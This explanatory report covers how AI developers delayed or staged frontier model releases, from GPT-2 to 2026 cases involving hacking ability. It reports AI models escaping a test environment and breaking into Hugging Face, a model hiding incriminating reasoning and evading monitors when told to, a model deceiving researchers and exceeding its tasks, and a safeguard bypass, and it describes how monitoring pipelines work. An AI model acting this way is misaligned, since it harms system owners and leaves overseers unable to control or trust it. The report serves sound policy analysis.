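# Delaying a general-purpose frontier AI model solely because of its cyber capability

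## What it means to delay a whole model over its hacking ability

A general-purpose frontier model is one of the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models of its time, built for many tasks, including programming, research, office work and conversation. The best of these models program so well that they can also find security flaws in other people's software and work out how to use them to break in. If a company postpones a model's release because of that one ability, it also delays everything else the model does, and the delay affects ordinary users and people who defend computer systems as well as attackers. Two American developers, Anthropic and OpenAI, made roughly this kind of decision in 2026. *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic's announcement of the first of these decisions, says cybercrime may already cost the world around $500 billion a year, though it calls the figure hard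 to estimate.

### One flaw from discovery to repair

Unbox is an invented program that opens compressed email attachments. A few volunteers maintain it, and thousands of companies run it inside their mail servers. Every compressed file begins with a number that is supposed to be the length of its contents. Years ago, a programmer wrote code that sets aside that much memory and then copies the contents in without checking that the number is correct. If the number is 100 bytes but the contents are 5,000, the extra bytes overwrite whatever the server keeps next to that space in memory. This flaw is a vulnerability, which means it lets someone make the software do what its owner did not allow.

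For years the flaw causes no trouble, because the length recorded in ordinary files is correct. Then somebody reads the code closely and notices the flaw. Until the volunteers learn about it, they can't fix it, and it is a zero-day.

An attacker who knows about the flaw still needs a way to use it to get into a mail server. A file with random surplus bytes will probably just crash the server. To take control, the attacker has to arrange the bytes so that they overwrite the exact spot where the server stores the address of its next instruction, and modern systems have protections that make this difficult. Working code or steps that do this are called an exploit. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, treats finding flaws and building exploits as separate capabilities, and an attacker needs both.

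If a friendly researcher finds a flaw before an attacker does and reports it privately to the volunteers, the volunteers have to reproduce it, judge how serious it is, correct the code and test that the correction breaks nothing else. Researchers usually set a deadline, after which they publish the details whether or not a fix is ready. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) sets a deadline of 90 days plus a further 45 for the flaws that one Anthropic model found.

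On day 30 the volunteers publish a new version of Unbox with one added line, which compares the stated length with the real one. This patch protects nobody until it is installed. Some companies install it that night. Others bought Unbox inside a larger product and must wait for the supplier's own update, and one hospital has a mail server that its staff have forgotten about. Meanwhile, anyone can compare the old version with the new one, spot the added line and work back to the flaw. Security researchers call a flaw an N-day when it is public but many machines still lack the fix. Carlini and colleagues found that their model could also turn N-days into exploits. The hospital replaces its server on day 210, which completes remediation 180 days after the patch came out.

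### Why the hacking comes with the coding

The researcher found the flaw in Unbox by reading the code and asking, at each line, what would happen if the input were not what the programmer expected. A volunteer who wanted the program to stop crashing would read the code the same way and find the same flaw. Their work differs only afterwards, when the volunteer adds a check and the researcher could start writing an exploit.

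Anthropic held back Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. On its *Project Glasswing* overview page, the company describes the model's strength in security as "a direct result of that broader capability", meaning its skill at coding and at working through long tasks on its own. A model that can understand and modify complex software can also find the weak points in it. Carlini and colleagues write that Anthropic did not explicitly train the model to hack. The ability came with general improvements in code, reasoning and autonomy, which also made the model better at patching.

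People usually call this dependence entanglement, though it is looser than that may sound. Anthropic's previous model, Claude Opus 4.6, was already good at finding and fixing flaws but almost never managed to build an exploit on its own, so a model can become good at finding flaws before it can exploit them. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* that exploit-building worried them most, because Mythos Preview could turn flaws into the building blocks of an exploit and then join the blocks into a complete attack. Anthropic's explanation is also a developer's account of how its own model came about, and it would take experiments to show that nobody can remove one skill and leave the other.

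Entanglement also makes it hard to separate good requests from bad ones. In June 2026 the US government objected to a way around the safeguards on a later Anthropic model. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) describes the method as essentially asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws.

### The developer's choices

A developer with such a model has options besides releasing or withholding it. The table lists the choices from least to most restrictive.

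| Choice | Who outside the company can use the hacking skill | Who outside the company can use the rest of the model |
|---|---|---|
| Release | Everyone | Everyone |
| Release with safeguards | People who get past the safeguards | Everyone, with some harmless requests blocked |
| Trusted access beside a safeguarded public version | Vetted defenders, and people who get past the safeguards | Everyone, with some harmless requests blocked |
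| Delay for everyone but defenders | Vetted defenders | Hardly anyone |
| Delay for everyone | Nobody except testers | Nobody except testers |

Safeguards are measures that block misuse of a model after its release. A developer can train the model to refuse certain requests, check who holds an account, or run a misuse classifier, a separate program that monitors requests, answers or the model's internal activity and stops what looks harmful. None of these works perfectly. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, its classifiers passed suspicious requests to a weaker model to answer. *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, and that some of those requests were harmless. Anthropic also thought it was probably impossible to rule out every method of switching the safeguards off, and aimed to make such methods slow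 and expensive to find.

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public with cyber safeguards, and gave Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with those safeguards lifted, to a small group of defenders and infrastructure providers. By October the company had turned this trusted access into a three-tier programme to which security professionals could apply.

Mythos Preview, two months before Fable 5, had no public version. The model went to several large technology companies, a bank, the Linux Foundation, and more than 40 other organizations that build or maintain important software. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model records that the terms of use restricted even these partners to cybersecurity work. A bank could use it to check its own code but not to write its reports. In August, OpenAI went further and withheld its model Astra from defenders too until the company had finished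 its safety work.

The table implies that if the safeguards on a public version work, replacing trusted access with a delay for everyone but defenders would deny the public the rest of the model without further restricting attackers, who could not use the hacking skill anyway. The argument for delay therefore depends heavily on how well safeguards work when the decision is made.

In practice the choices overlap, because a developer can release a model to one group of users after another, which is called a staged release. OpenAI opened Astra to selected organizations on 3 September 2026 and promised it to paying customers within days, as Axios reported in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026).

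### Harm without a malicious user

*Path to Astra* (2026) describes two ways Astra could cause severe harm, both of which OpenAI prepared for. In the first, a malicious user directs the model. For example, a criminal asks for a way into company mail servers, and the model finds the flaw in Unbox and writes the exploit. In the second, the model breaks into a system without being asked to. For example, staff at the developer give it a hard task on a closed test network whose mail server runs Unbox, and the model breaks through the server to reach something that would help with the task.

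There is already an example of this second route. OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that its models had escaped from a closed test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Astra was not involved. The break-in happened during testing, so postponing a launch could not have prevented it.

It therefore matters what a developer delays. It can delay training, which produces the model or its successor, internal use by the company's own staff and automated systems, or general release. OpenAI did some of each in August. It paused part of its training for two weeks and kept its largest planned training run on hold, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), and it stopped internal work with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security rules.

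A company can also delay only the release and continue with the other two. In August, Anthropic described an unreleased "Model 2" that it used heavily for coding and generating data but had no plan to release, as Axios reported in *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). This keeps the model away from malicious users unless someone steals it, and the company still benefits from the model's work. But it does little to stop the model from acting without authorization inside the company.

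News reports do not always distinguish between delaying a model's release and delaying its training. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic announced a delay of at least six weeks. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) described a delay to the model's release, while *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) described a delay to its training. The passages Johnson quotes from the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, concern general release and internal use.

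### When hacking ability is the only reason

A developer delays a model solely because of its cyber capability if it would have shipped the same model with weaker hacking skills. The developer may have other worries, as long as none of them would have stopped the release.

The decisions on Mythos Preview and Astra both come close to delaying a model solely over its hacking ability. Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview "largely" because of its cyber skills, according to the System Card, and judged the catastrophic risks it assessed in other areas to be low. Its policy on dangerous capabilities did not require the decision. Axios wrote in *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) that Astra might be the first public example of a leading developer slowing a model specifically over cyber concerns. OpenAI could not at first rule out that Astra had reached Critical, the highest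 level of cyber capability in its Preparedness Framework, which sets its rules for handling dangerous abilities. A model reaches Critical if it can, without human help, find zero-days in many well-protected critical systems and build working exploits for them, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when given only a general goal.

The delay of the same model's next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, does not count as a delay over hacking ability alone. Beaumont (2026) reported in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* that OpenAI held it back in September because it had become more persistent at its tasks and the company was concerned about unauthorized behaviour. OpenAI was already selling GPT-6 Astra, which it had rated Critical for hacking ability. That level of ability had not been enough to keep a model off the market, so the new version's conduct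 must have led to the delay.

The line is harder to draw when a model behaves no worse than its predecessors but could do more damage on the rare occasions when it misbehaves. The added skill is then the deciding factor, so it seems fair to count the delay as one over cyber capability. An order from outside is a different case, because the developer has not chosen to hold the model back. According to Fortune (2026), the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 on 12 June, and access returned around the end of that month.

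### What the time is for

A delay can give defenders time to fix software flaws and the developer time to build safeguards. Anthropic gave both reasons in April. It wanted defenders to search their own software with a tool that most attackers lacked, and it wanted to develop ways to block the model's most dangerous outputs before the public got anything comparable.

The developer's own engineers are responsible for safeguards, but fixing flaws depends on thousands of maintainers, suppliers and system owners whom the developer does not control, such as the volunteers behind Unbox and the hospital with the forgotten server. A patched mail server is safe from that flaw whichever model an attacker uses, while a classifier on Anthropic's model does nothing to stop an attacker who uses another developer's model. A delay for everyone, including defenders, gives the developer time to work on safeguards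 but gives defenders hardly any head start, because only the developer and its testers can use the model to look for flaws.

Anthropic's release date depended on when its safeguards were ready. On 2 June, in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), the company wrote that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had yet built safeguards strong enough for the general release of a model like Mythos Preview. It also described checking, reporting and patching the flaws already found as the new bottleneck. On 9 June it said its safeguards were ready and launched Fable 5, a model of the same class. The launch announcement did not make the release conditional on how many of those flaws had been fixed.

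How dangerous must a general-purpose frontier model's hacking ability be before its developer should delay the whole model for that reason alone, and how long should the delay last?

- 7 April 2026: Anthropic announces Mythos Preview, for defenders only.
- 9 June 2026: Anthropic launches Fable 5 for the public.
- 7 August to 3 September 2026: OpenAI holds back GPT-6 Astra.
- 30 November 2026: Anthropic announces a delay of at least six weeks.

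## Models withheld or released in stages before 2026

Developers held back finished models several times before Mythos Preview and Astra, for periods of about a week to nine months. The best documented case is GPT-2, which OpenAI announced in February 2019 but did not release in full until November.

### GPT-2

OpenAI trained GPT-2 to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of text from the internet. Given an opening sentence, the model continued in the same style, sometimes for a page or more. It produced reasonable text about half the time on subjects common in its training data. It also sometimes described impossible events, such as fires burning under water.

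OpenAI worried that GPT-2 would make believable text too easy to produce. *Better language models and their implications* (2019) lists misleading news articles, impersonation, faked or abusive social media posts, and phishing (messages that trick people into giving away passwords or money) as possible misuses. The company published a version less than a tenth of the full size and withheld the full model, its training data and the training code. It called this an experiment and was not sure that the decision was right. It knew that some other researchers could reproduce the model, but hoped that fewer organizations would do so at first and that the field would have more time to discuss the consequences.

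At first OpenAI gave no plan for releasing the full model. In May it switched to a staged release of four models with different numbers of parameters, the adjustable values that a model learns in training. The February model had 124 million. OpenAI released a model with 355 million in May and one with 774 million in August. In May it gave no date for the full model, which had 1.5 billion, and in August it said only that it expected to release it in a few months. The full model came out on 5 November, as The Next Web reported in *Remember that scary AI text-generator that was too dangerous to release?* (2019). In deciding on the May release, OpenAI considered how easily people could get convincing text out of each size, how much demand there was for good uses, and how soon others might publish something similar. It thought many groups could already train a model like the one with 355 million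 parameters.

Meanwhile, four research institutions studied the larger GPT-2 models. In a Cornell University study, 72% of one group found news articles written by GPT-2 credible, compared with 83% for real New York Times articles. A person had picked some of the GPT-2 articles, as a propagandist would. In a later Cornell survey, readers rated the credibility of the full model's text 6.91 out of 10, compared with 6.72 for the 774-million-parameter version, which was already public. OpenAI cited this small difference as a reason to release the full model.

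A centre on extremism at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies gave GPT-2 extra training on white supremacist, jihadist, Marxist and anarchist material, and got a model that wrote propaganda for each. Machine-written text was also hard to detect. In August, OpenAI estimated that a usable detector would need to be right at least 99.9% of the time, but the one it published in November caught about 95% of the full model's text. That is too low when few articles are machine-written. If one article in a hundred is, a detector that is right 95% of the time on both human and machine text would catch 95 of the 100 fakes in a set of 10,000 articles, but wrongly flag 495 of the 9,900 genuine ones. OpenAI learned a good deal about the risk over the nine months, but no defence emerged that worked on its own.

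### The copies

By August, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and most of them cooperated. Hugging Face decided not to release a large version of its own, and the Allen Institute for AI staged the release of its similar model, Grover. An independent researcher, Connor Leahy, announced that he would publish a copy in defiance of OpenAI but changed his mind after talking to the company and others, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University.

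*OpenGPT-2*, by Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues, describes how two master's students at Brown University, with no earlier experience in language modelling, adapted Grover's code to train a model as large as the one OpenAI was withholding. The computing would have cost about $50,000 at cloud prices. The students had put their model online by the end of August, so OpenAI's restriction kept a model of this kind from the public for roughly six months. OpenAI kept to its staged plan for another two months, even though larger models had come out by then, because it wanted to give the field an example of a complete staged release.

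Cohen also thought the delay did harm. He told MIT Technology Review for *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019) that large language models were the best tools for spotting text written by the same models, so withholding them slowed research on countermeasures more than it slowed copying. A similar objection applies to withholding any model that is useful for defence. Anthropic partly addressed it by giving Mythos Preview to defenders, as OpenAI had done on a small scale through its partnerships in 2019.

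### Whether the harm came

OpenAI had seen no strong evidence of misuse by the final release. This is weak evidence for either side. The public had only the smaller versions until late August, so hardly anyone could have misused the full one, and OpenAI acknowledged that it could not be aware of every threat.

GPT-3, the larger successor, provides better evidence. Customers used it through OpenAI's servers, where the company could watch for abuse. According to OpenAI's *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022), the company stopped hundreds of actors, whose purposes went well beyond the political disinformation it had worried about most. Some wrote spam for dubious medical products, and others used the model for racist role-play. OpenAI had capped the length of the model's answers because it expected long fake articles, but in a pilot study, limits on output made little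 difference to the number of violations. A developer that delays a release to build safeguards can therefore build the wrong ones if it misjudges how the model will be misused.

In 2025, OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* described the company's approach to GPT-2 as "outsized caution" and attributed it to an old belief that very powerful AI would arrive in one sudden jump. *OpenAI's ex-policy lead accuses the company of 'rewriting' its AI safety history* (Nolan, 2025) reported that Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI who had been closely involved in the release, rejected this account. He wrote that no such belief lay behind the decision and that many security experts had thanked the company at the time. He feared that the new account would set a standard under which a company keeps releasing models unless someone has overwhelming evidence of imminent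 danger.

Jack Clark, OpenAI's policy director in 2019 and later a co-founder of Anthropic, argued that forecasts of AI harms tend to come true eventually, but that forecasters have a poor record of predicting when, on what scale and how badly (quoted in Willison, 2024, *GPT-2 five years later*). If he is right, this is a serious problem for anyone deciding how long to delay a model, because they could be right about a harm and still delay at the wrong time. Willison also noted that by 2024, training a model of GPT-2's class from scratch cost around $20.

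### The charge of publicity

Many academic researchers thought GPT-2 was nothing special and that OpenAI had no reason to withhold it except to generate media hype. Howard (2019) summarized their complaint a day after the announcement in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2*. OpenAI had made the complaint easy to believe by letting a few journalists try the full model before outside researchers could, which led to headlines including "Brace for the robot apocalypse."

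OpenAI's later actions suggest that the staged release was more than a publicity stunt. It gave the model to outsiders who were looking for problems, published their findings and then released the full model, though not all of its training data. But it did want people to notice. Clark told MIT Technology Review that the field would need historical examples of how to handle high-stakes research, and that OpenAI was creating one. Chip Huyen, an engineer at Nvidia, saw little use in staging the release of a model that was so easy to copy, but thought the precedent might help later projects.

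OpenAI had compared withholding GPT-2 to responsible disclosure, the practice of keeping a software flaw quiet until its maker has a patch. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, replied that nobody could patch society against fake news, so no finite wait would reduce the risk. This is a good objection to delaying GPT-2, but a much weaker one to delaying a model that finds software flaws. Maintainers can fix those flaws, so a delay can help if they get the reports and act in time.

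### Later cases

A staged release can also fail if someone leaks the model. In 2022, Stability AI first offered its image generator Stable Diffusion on its own servers, intending to publish the model's files later. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) records that the files leaked after 12 days.

Anthropic had finished a first version of its model Claude before OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022, and held it back for roughly six months. In a March 2025 talk at the Council on Foreign Relations, *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, Amodei said the company was unsure how safe the new technology was and whether it wanted to start a race. The launch of ChatGPT then started one. Amodei thought the delay had "real commercial consequences", but he did not say what Anthropic had done with the time. He was answering a question about whether the company's talk of its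 mission was just marketing, so he had a reason to stress the sacrifice.

OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it in March 2023. The system card describes months spent testing the model, with help from more than 50 outside experts, and training it to refuse harmful requests. Hacking was one of many concerns, and the testers found that GPT-4 could explain some software flaws but was poor at building exploits. It is debatable whether the gap between training and release counts as a delay, since any company needs time to turn a trained model into a product.

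In February 2025, days before the planned release of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, members of Anthropic's safety team warned Amodei that the model might help someone make biological weapons. Anthropic's policy already required stronger safeguards for any model that could significantly help a person with basic technical knowledge make such a weapon. Until those safeguards were ready, the company would have to weaken the model, block some of its answers or not release it. Bloomberg Businessweek reported that the testers, working with outside biosecurity experts, offered to finish within 72 hours, but Amodei told them to take longer. After almost a week they concluded that the model was below the policy's threshold, and Anthropic released it slightly late. Amodei called even that short delay "painful". It was short because the testers had only one question to answer about the model, and nobody outside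 the company had to fix anything first.

In July 2025, OpenAI postponed the release of an open-weight model, one whose files anyone can download, run and alter. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the company needed to run more safety tests and could not take the files back once they were released. OpenAI released the model on 5 August, about three weeks later than planned. Earlier that year, the company had written that a developer sharing a model's files should consider how a malicious person might modify it. Before the release, its researchers made such modifications themselves, training the model to be as dangerous as they could in biology and hacking. They judged that it stayed below the company's High level in both.

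| Model | Stated fear | Restriction | Work in the meantime | Other developers | Did the harm follow? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | Fake news, impersonation, spam | Nine months, in four sizes | Partner studies, work on detection | Several copied it; one copy public by late August | No strong evidence by November 2019 |
| First Claude | Unknown safety, starting a race | About six months | No details from Amodei | OpenAI launched ChatGPT | A race began anyway |
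| GPT-4 | Many kinds of misuse and error | About seven months from training to release | Outside testing, training to refuse | No public equal before the release | No single fear to check |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Help with biological weapons | Days | Almost a week of tests | Rivals were rushing out models | Tests did not bear out the fear |
| OpenAI's open-weight model | Dangerous abilities that nobody could recall | About three weeks | More safety tests | Other open-weight models already public | Tests did not bear out the fear |

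These five cases are a very small sample, and they are not independent. All of them come from two companies, and Amodei and Clark both signed the GPT-2 announcement before they left to found Anthropic. The developers also chose when to delay and mostly chose what to tell the public. A company that had similar concerns but released on schedule would have little reason to mention them, so the table probably leaves out the most useful comparisons.

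Nobody knows what would have happened without the delays. If OpenAI had released all of GPT-2 in February 2019, spammers might have flooded the internet with its output, or they might have found the model too unreliable to use. The quiet months that followed are consistent with both possibilities. The copies limited what the delay could have achieved, since after August anyone could download the full-sized one from Brown.

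No developer in these cases gave a measured ability to hack as its main reason for the delay. The closest case is OpenAI's open-weight model, for which OpenAI tested hacking and one other ability in depth. The earlier delays therefore offer no example of software maintainers using the time to patch flaws that the withheld model had found.

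## The delays of 2026

In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI each withheld a model from the public mainly because of its hacking ability. Anthropic released a similar model nine weeks after announcing its decision, and OpenAI released the model it had withheld after just under four weeks. Each company ended the delay when it judged its own safeguards good enough. Both companies also postponed training runs, internal use and other releases that year, often for reasons largely unrelated to hacking ability.

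### Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

Anthropic had its first Mythos-class models in February, according to an October post by Amodei that Constantin (2026) covered in *I take responsibility*. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April, many partners had already been using it for several weeks. Anthropic had used the model to find thousands of zero-days, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. It let an attacker crash any machine running OpenBSD just by connecting to it.

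Anthropic expected models with similar skills to spread soon, perhaps to people who would not use them safely, and it started Project Glasswing to give defenders a head start. The eleven outside launch partners were Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, Nvidia and Palo Alto Networks. They make or run much of the software that others depend on, so fixing a flaw at one of them can protect a great many users. The 40-odd other organizations could scan both their own software and open-source software. Maintainers of open-source projects could also apply for access through a separate programme.

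Anthropic promised up to $100 million in credits for using the model. Once the credits ran out, participants would pay $25 per million tokens sent to the model and $125 per million tokens it produced (a token is a short piece of text, often part of a word). Anthropic also gave $4 million in cash to open-source security, equal to 4% of the maximum credits. The Linux Foundation received $2.5 million of this for the security projects Alpha-Omega and OpenSSF, and the Apache Software Foundation received $1.5 million. Participants could use the credits to write patches as well as find flaws, but open-source maintainers still had to check each report and patch.

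In return, partners agreed to share what they learned as far as they could. Anthropic promised to report publicly within 90 days on the project's lessons and on the fixed flaws that it could disclose. For many flaws that were still unpatched, it published only a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from the flaw's details. The hash doesn't reveal the flaw, but once Anthropic publishes the details, anyone can recompute the hash and confirm that the company had those details in April.

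Anthropic wrote that defending the world's computer systems might take years, while AI was likely to advance substantially within months. It didn't plan to release Mythos Preview to the public. It planned to test and improve new safeguards on an upcoming model from its less dangerous Opus series, and later release other Mythos-class models. It released one of these, Fable 5, on 9 June, 63 days after the announcement and 27 days before the deadline for its public report.

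In his post, Amodei puts the delay at about four months, from February to June. The public waited that long for a certain level of ability, but Anthropic did not hold back a finished product for all of that time. Fable 5 was a different model from Mythos Preview, and Anthropic would have needed some of those months to test and prepare even a harmless model. The nine weeks after the announcement are probably a better estimate of the delay, because by April Mythos Preview was ready enough for more than 50 organizations to use.

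Anthropic's concerns broadened during the delay. In April it wrote almost entirely about hacking. By June it was no longer certain that blocking a narrow set of questions about biological weapons was enough, so Fable 5's classifiers diverted most biology and chemistry questions to a weaker model. The classifiers also covered distillation, in which a rival trains its own model on another model's answers. Anthropic knew that these safeguards were too broad but accepted this to launch sooner.

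Fable 5 stayed available for three days. On the afternoon of 12 June, the US government ordered Anthropic to stop any foreign national from using Fable 5 or Mythos 5, inside or outside the country. Anthropic said in a statement quoted by Willison (2026) that the order applied even to its own foreign employees and that, to comply, it had to switch off both models for everyone. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), a client guide from the law firm Greenberg Traurig, describes the order as an escalation in the use of export controls on AI. Defenders lost access to Mythos 5 along with everyone else, although Anthropic's other models stayed available.

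Customers got Fable 5 back on 1 July, according to *Fable's Return and Fallout*. The US Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, said the government had spent the time working with Anthropic to ensure the model was in "alignment" with US interests, Fortune reported. The public had access to a model of this class for only three of the 85 days between the April announcement and 1 July. Anthropic's own decision kept such a model from the public for 63 days, and the government's order did so for another 19.

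### The training pause after the Hugging Face break-in

OpenAI's slowdown began with the break-in at Hugging Face in July, before the company knew how capable Astra was. CyberInsider reported that OpenAI's models had changed files there as well as gaining access. In response, OpenAI stopped its most capable models from running in research systems where they could execute code or use tools that reached the internet. It soon restored a more restricted way to run code, then reviewed the affected work job by job to decide what could resume.

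The two-week training pause covered reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release, including some of Astra's training. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, and the training strengthens whatever behaviour earned a high score. If the tasks involve running code and using tools, the model can do damage during training. It can also learn to cheat for a high score.

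OpenAI used the time to isolate these training systems from the internet and from one another, so that a model that broke out of one would not automatically reach the rest. It removed shared services that might be vulnerable and cut the number of standing access rights. It also extended its monitoring, which had mainly covered the work it considered riskiest, to all reinforcement learning and all tests with tools for any model at least as capable as the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol.

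In the new system, detectors check the model's internal activity at every token it produces. They pass anything suspicious to slower and more expensive automated investigators, which examine the model's actions and any reasoning it has written down. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes. For the most serious alerts, staff have another 30 minutes to establish that the alarm was false, and are expected to stop the work if they can't. The company estimated that monitoring added roughly 20% to the computing cost of running the models it covered.

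OpenAI later concluded from further tests that the safeguards on its public products would have prevented the break-in. If so, its models had weaker safeguards in the company's own test than in those products. Stricter rules for training and testing could close that gap.

OpenAI paused this training in response to what other models had done, and would presumably have done so even if Astra had turned out to be mediocre at hacking. In the first week of August, before OpenAI announced anything about Astra's abilities, Michael Dalton, a member of its technical staff, told the Black Hat security conference that the company was "consciously slowing down research to enhance security", according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

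### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI concluded on the night of 6 August that it could no longer rule out the Critical level for Astra, and it published this conclusion the next day. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company based the conclusion on test results from the previous few days and the views of experts. It had rated its earlier models no higher than High.

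OpenAI restricted internal work with Astra and began to monitor every use of the model with tools, during training and otherwise. It also planned tests with government agencies and a few AI safety organizations. A White House official told Axios that the company had voluntarily informed the administration that it would delay the release.

Astra came out on 3 September, 27 days after the announcement. The finding delayed the release by at most 27 days, and probably by less, because OpenAI had not announced a release date and would have needed some time to prepare a launch anyway.

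On 28 August OpenAI restarted its largest planned training run under new security rules, after holding it back for longer than the initial two weeks. The larger runs were for later versions of Astra, so the September release did not depend on them. Some smaller experimental runs were still on hold on 1 September.

To prepare for the release, OpenAI trained Astra to refuse more harmful requests and to refuse a wider range of them from accounts that looked risky. It also added monitors that can stop a customer's task if the model seems to be doing something without permission. The company warned that these would sometimes interrupt legitimate work, including work unrelated to security.

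By 1 September, new evidence had led OpenAI to believe that Astra did now meet the definition of Critical. Among other things, the model had found new flaws in a well-protected web browser and combined them into an attack that could run commands on the user's computer. OpenAI released Astra two days later. The finding didn't prolong the delay, because OpenAI's framework lets it release a Critical model if safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk of severe harm, and the company had decided that Astra's did.

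Monitoring, one of those safeguards, was in place after four weeks, but it depends partly on reading the reasoning that a model writes down as it works, and Astra's reasoning was harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published on the day of the release, disclosed that Astra was better than Sol at controlling this text and less likely to include anything incriminating in it. When researchers told Astra to evade the monitors, it sometimes succeeded. OpenAI released the model anyway, partly because it was less likely than Sol to break safety rules when nobody had told it to.

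OpenAI also gave access in a different order from Anthropic. Glasswing's partners had Mythos Preview for at least nine weeks before the public got Fable 5. With Astra, only a small group of testers could use the advanced hacking functions at launch, and other defenders would get them later through Daybreak Blue, OpenAI's trusted-access programme. Before the launch, those other defenders benefited only from OpenAI's own testing. Astra had found two zero-days during one evaluation, and the company was reporting them to the maintainers.

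### Why Axios could call Astra a first

In April, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) described Anthropic as the first AI company to limit a new model to a handpicked group because of the model's hacking ability. In August, Axios described OpenAI's decision to slow Astra's progress as another possible first.

These claims are compatible because Anthropic had limited who could use Mythos Preview but had not announced any slowdown in developing it or its successors. Two months later it launched Mythos 5, which it described as comparable to Mythos Preview or somewhat stronger. OpenAI stopped some internal work on Astra, which slowed the model's development as well as its release.

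Anthropic's safety policy previously committed it to pausing the training of powerful models if their abilities outran its means of controlling them. The company dropped this commitment in February 2026, arguing that if one careful developer paused while others carried on without strong protections, the world could end up less safe.

Unlike Anthropic's decision on Mythos Preview, OpenAI's followed from a rule. OpenAI first published its framework in December 2023, well before any of its models came close to the Critical level. A threshold set in advance is harder to dismiss when a valuable model crosses it. But OpenAI itself still decides whether a model has crossed the threshold and whether the safeguards are sufficient, so the rule limits the company less than it might seem to.

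Axios was right to write "could be", since companies may have slowed earlier models without telling anyone. It is also hard to tell how much of the August slowdown was due to Astra's cyber ability. OpenAI was already tightening security after the Hugging Face break-in and would have had to move much of its research to safer systems anyway.

### GPT-6.1 Astra and GLM-5.3

OpenAI had planned to launch GPT-6.1 Astra in October as a major improvement on GPT-6 Astra at doing tasks without human help, but called off the launch on 28 September. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) reported that in internal tests the model had ignored instructions, gone beyond its assigned tasks and tried to deceive researchers. According to *GPT-6.1 Astra Pulled Over Deceptive AI Behavior* (Cross, 2026), Saachi Jain, who leads safety work at OpenAI, said the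 model fell short of the company's standards for staying within scope, acting only with authorization and reporting honestly on what it had done.

Less than four weeks earlier, OpenAI had described GPT-6 Astra as its best-aligned model so far. The improvement evidently did not carry over to the next version, so a developer can't assume that safety work done during one delay will cover the next model. OpenAI was still releasing other models, and had launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna the week before.

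Beaumont reported this as a delay, but Cross, Gangwar and Moon (2026), in *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*, all reported that OpenAI had cancelled the release. If they are right, there is no delay to compare in length with the others, and OpenAI's customers would have to wait for a better-behaved successor.

Z.ai, a Chinese developer, reportedly postponed releasing the weights of its open-weight model GLM-5.3 by about two weeks. Anthropic said in October that GLM-5.3 nearly matched Mythos at building exploits, as Constantin noted. A delay matters more for an open-weight model in one respect, because nobody can recall the weights once they are released. But two weeks is much shorter than the 90 days Anthropic gives maintainers to fix a flaw, and it is unclear whether Z.ai waited because of the model's hacking ability.

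### Anthropic's November delays

In the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, Amodei (2026) presented several steps Anthropic had taken voluntarily, including three delays, as a first move towards the laws he was proposing.

Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers. Amodei, quoted by Johnson, explained that the classifiers did not yet meet the standard that more capable models require. The pause had delayed some launches, and he did not say how long it would last.

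The company had also limited its staff's use of one frontier model while it continued testing and strengthened its monitoring and controls. These limits resemble OpenAI's restrictions on internal work with Astra in August.

Finally, Anthropic had delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the stage in which a model learns from a large body of text and other data, before the developer trains it for particular tasks and behaviour. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces a paragraph in which Amodei explains that he wanted the time mainly to protect the model's weights and improve its alignment. Anyone who stole the weights, which are the model's parameters, could run the model without Anthropic's classifiers. If Anthropic was not satisfied with its progress by January, it could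 wait longer.

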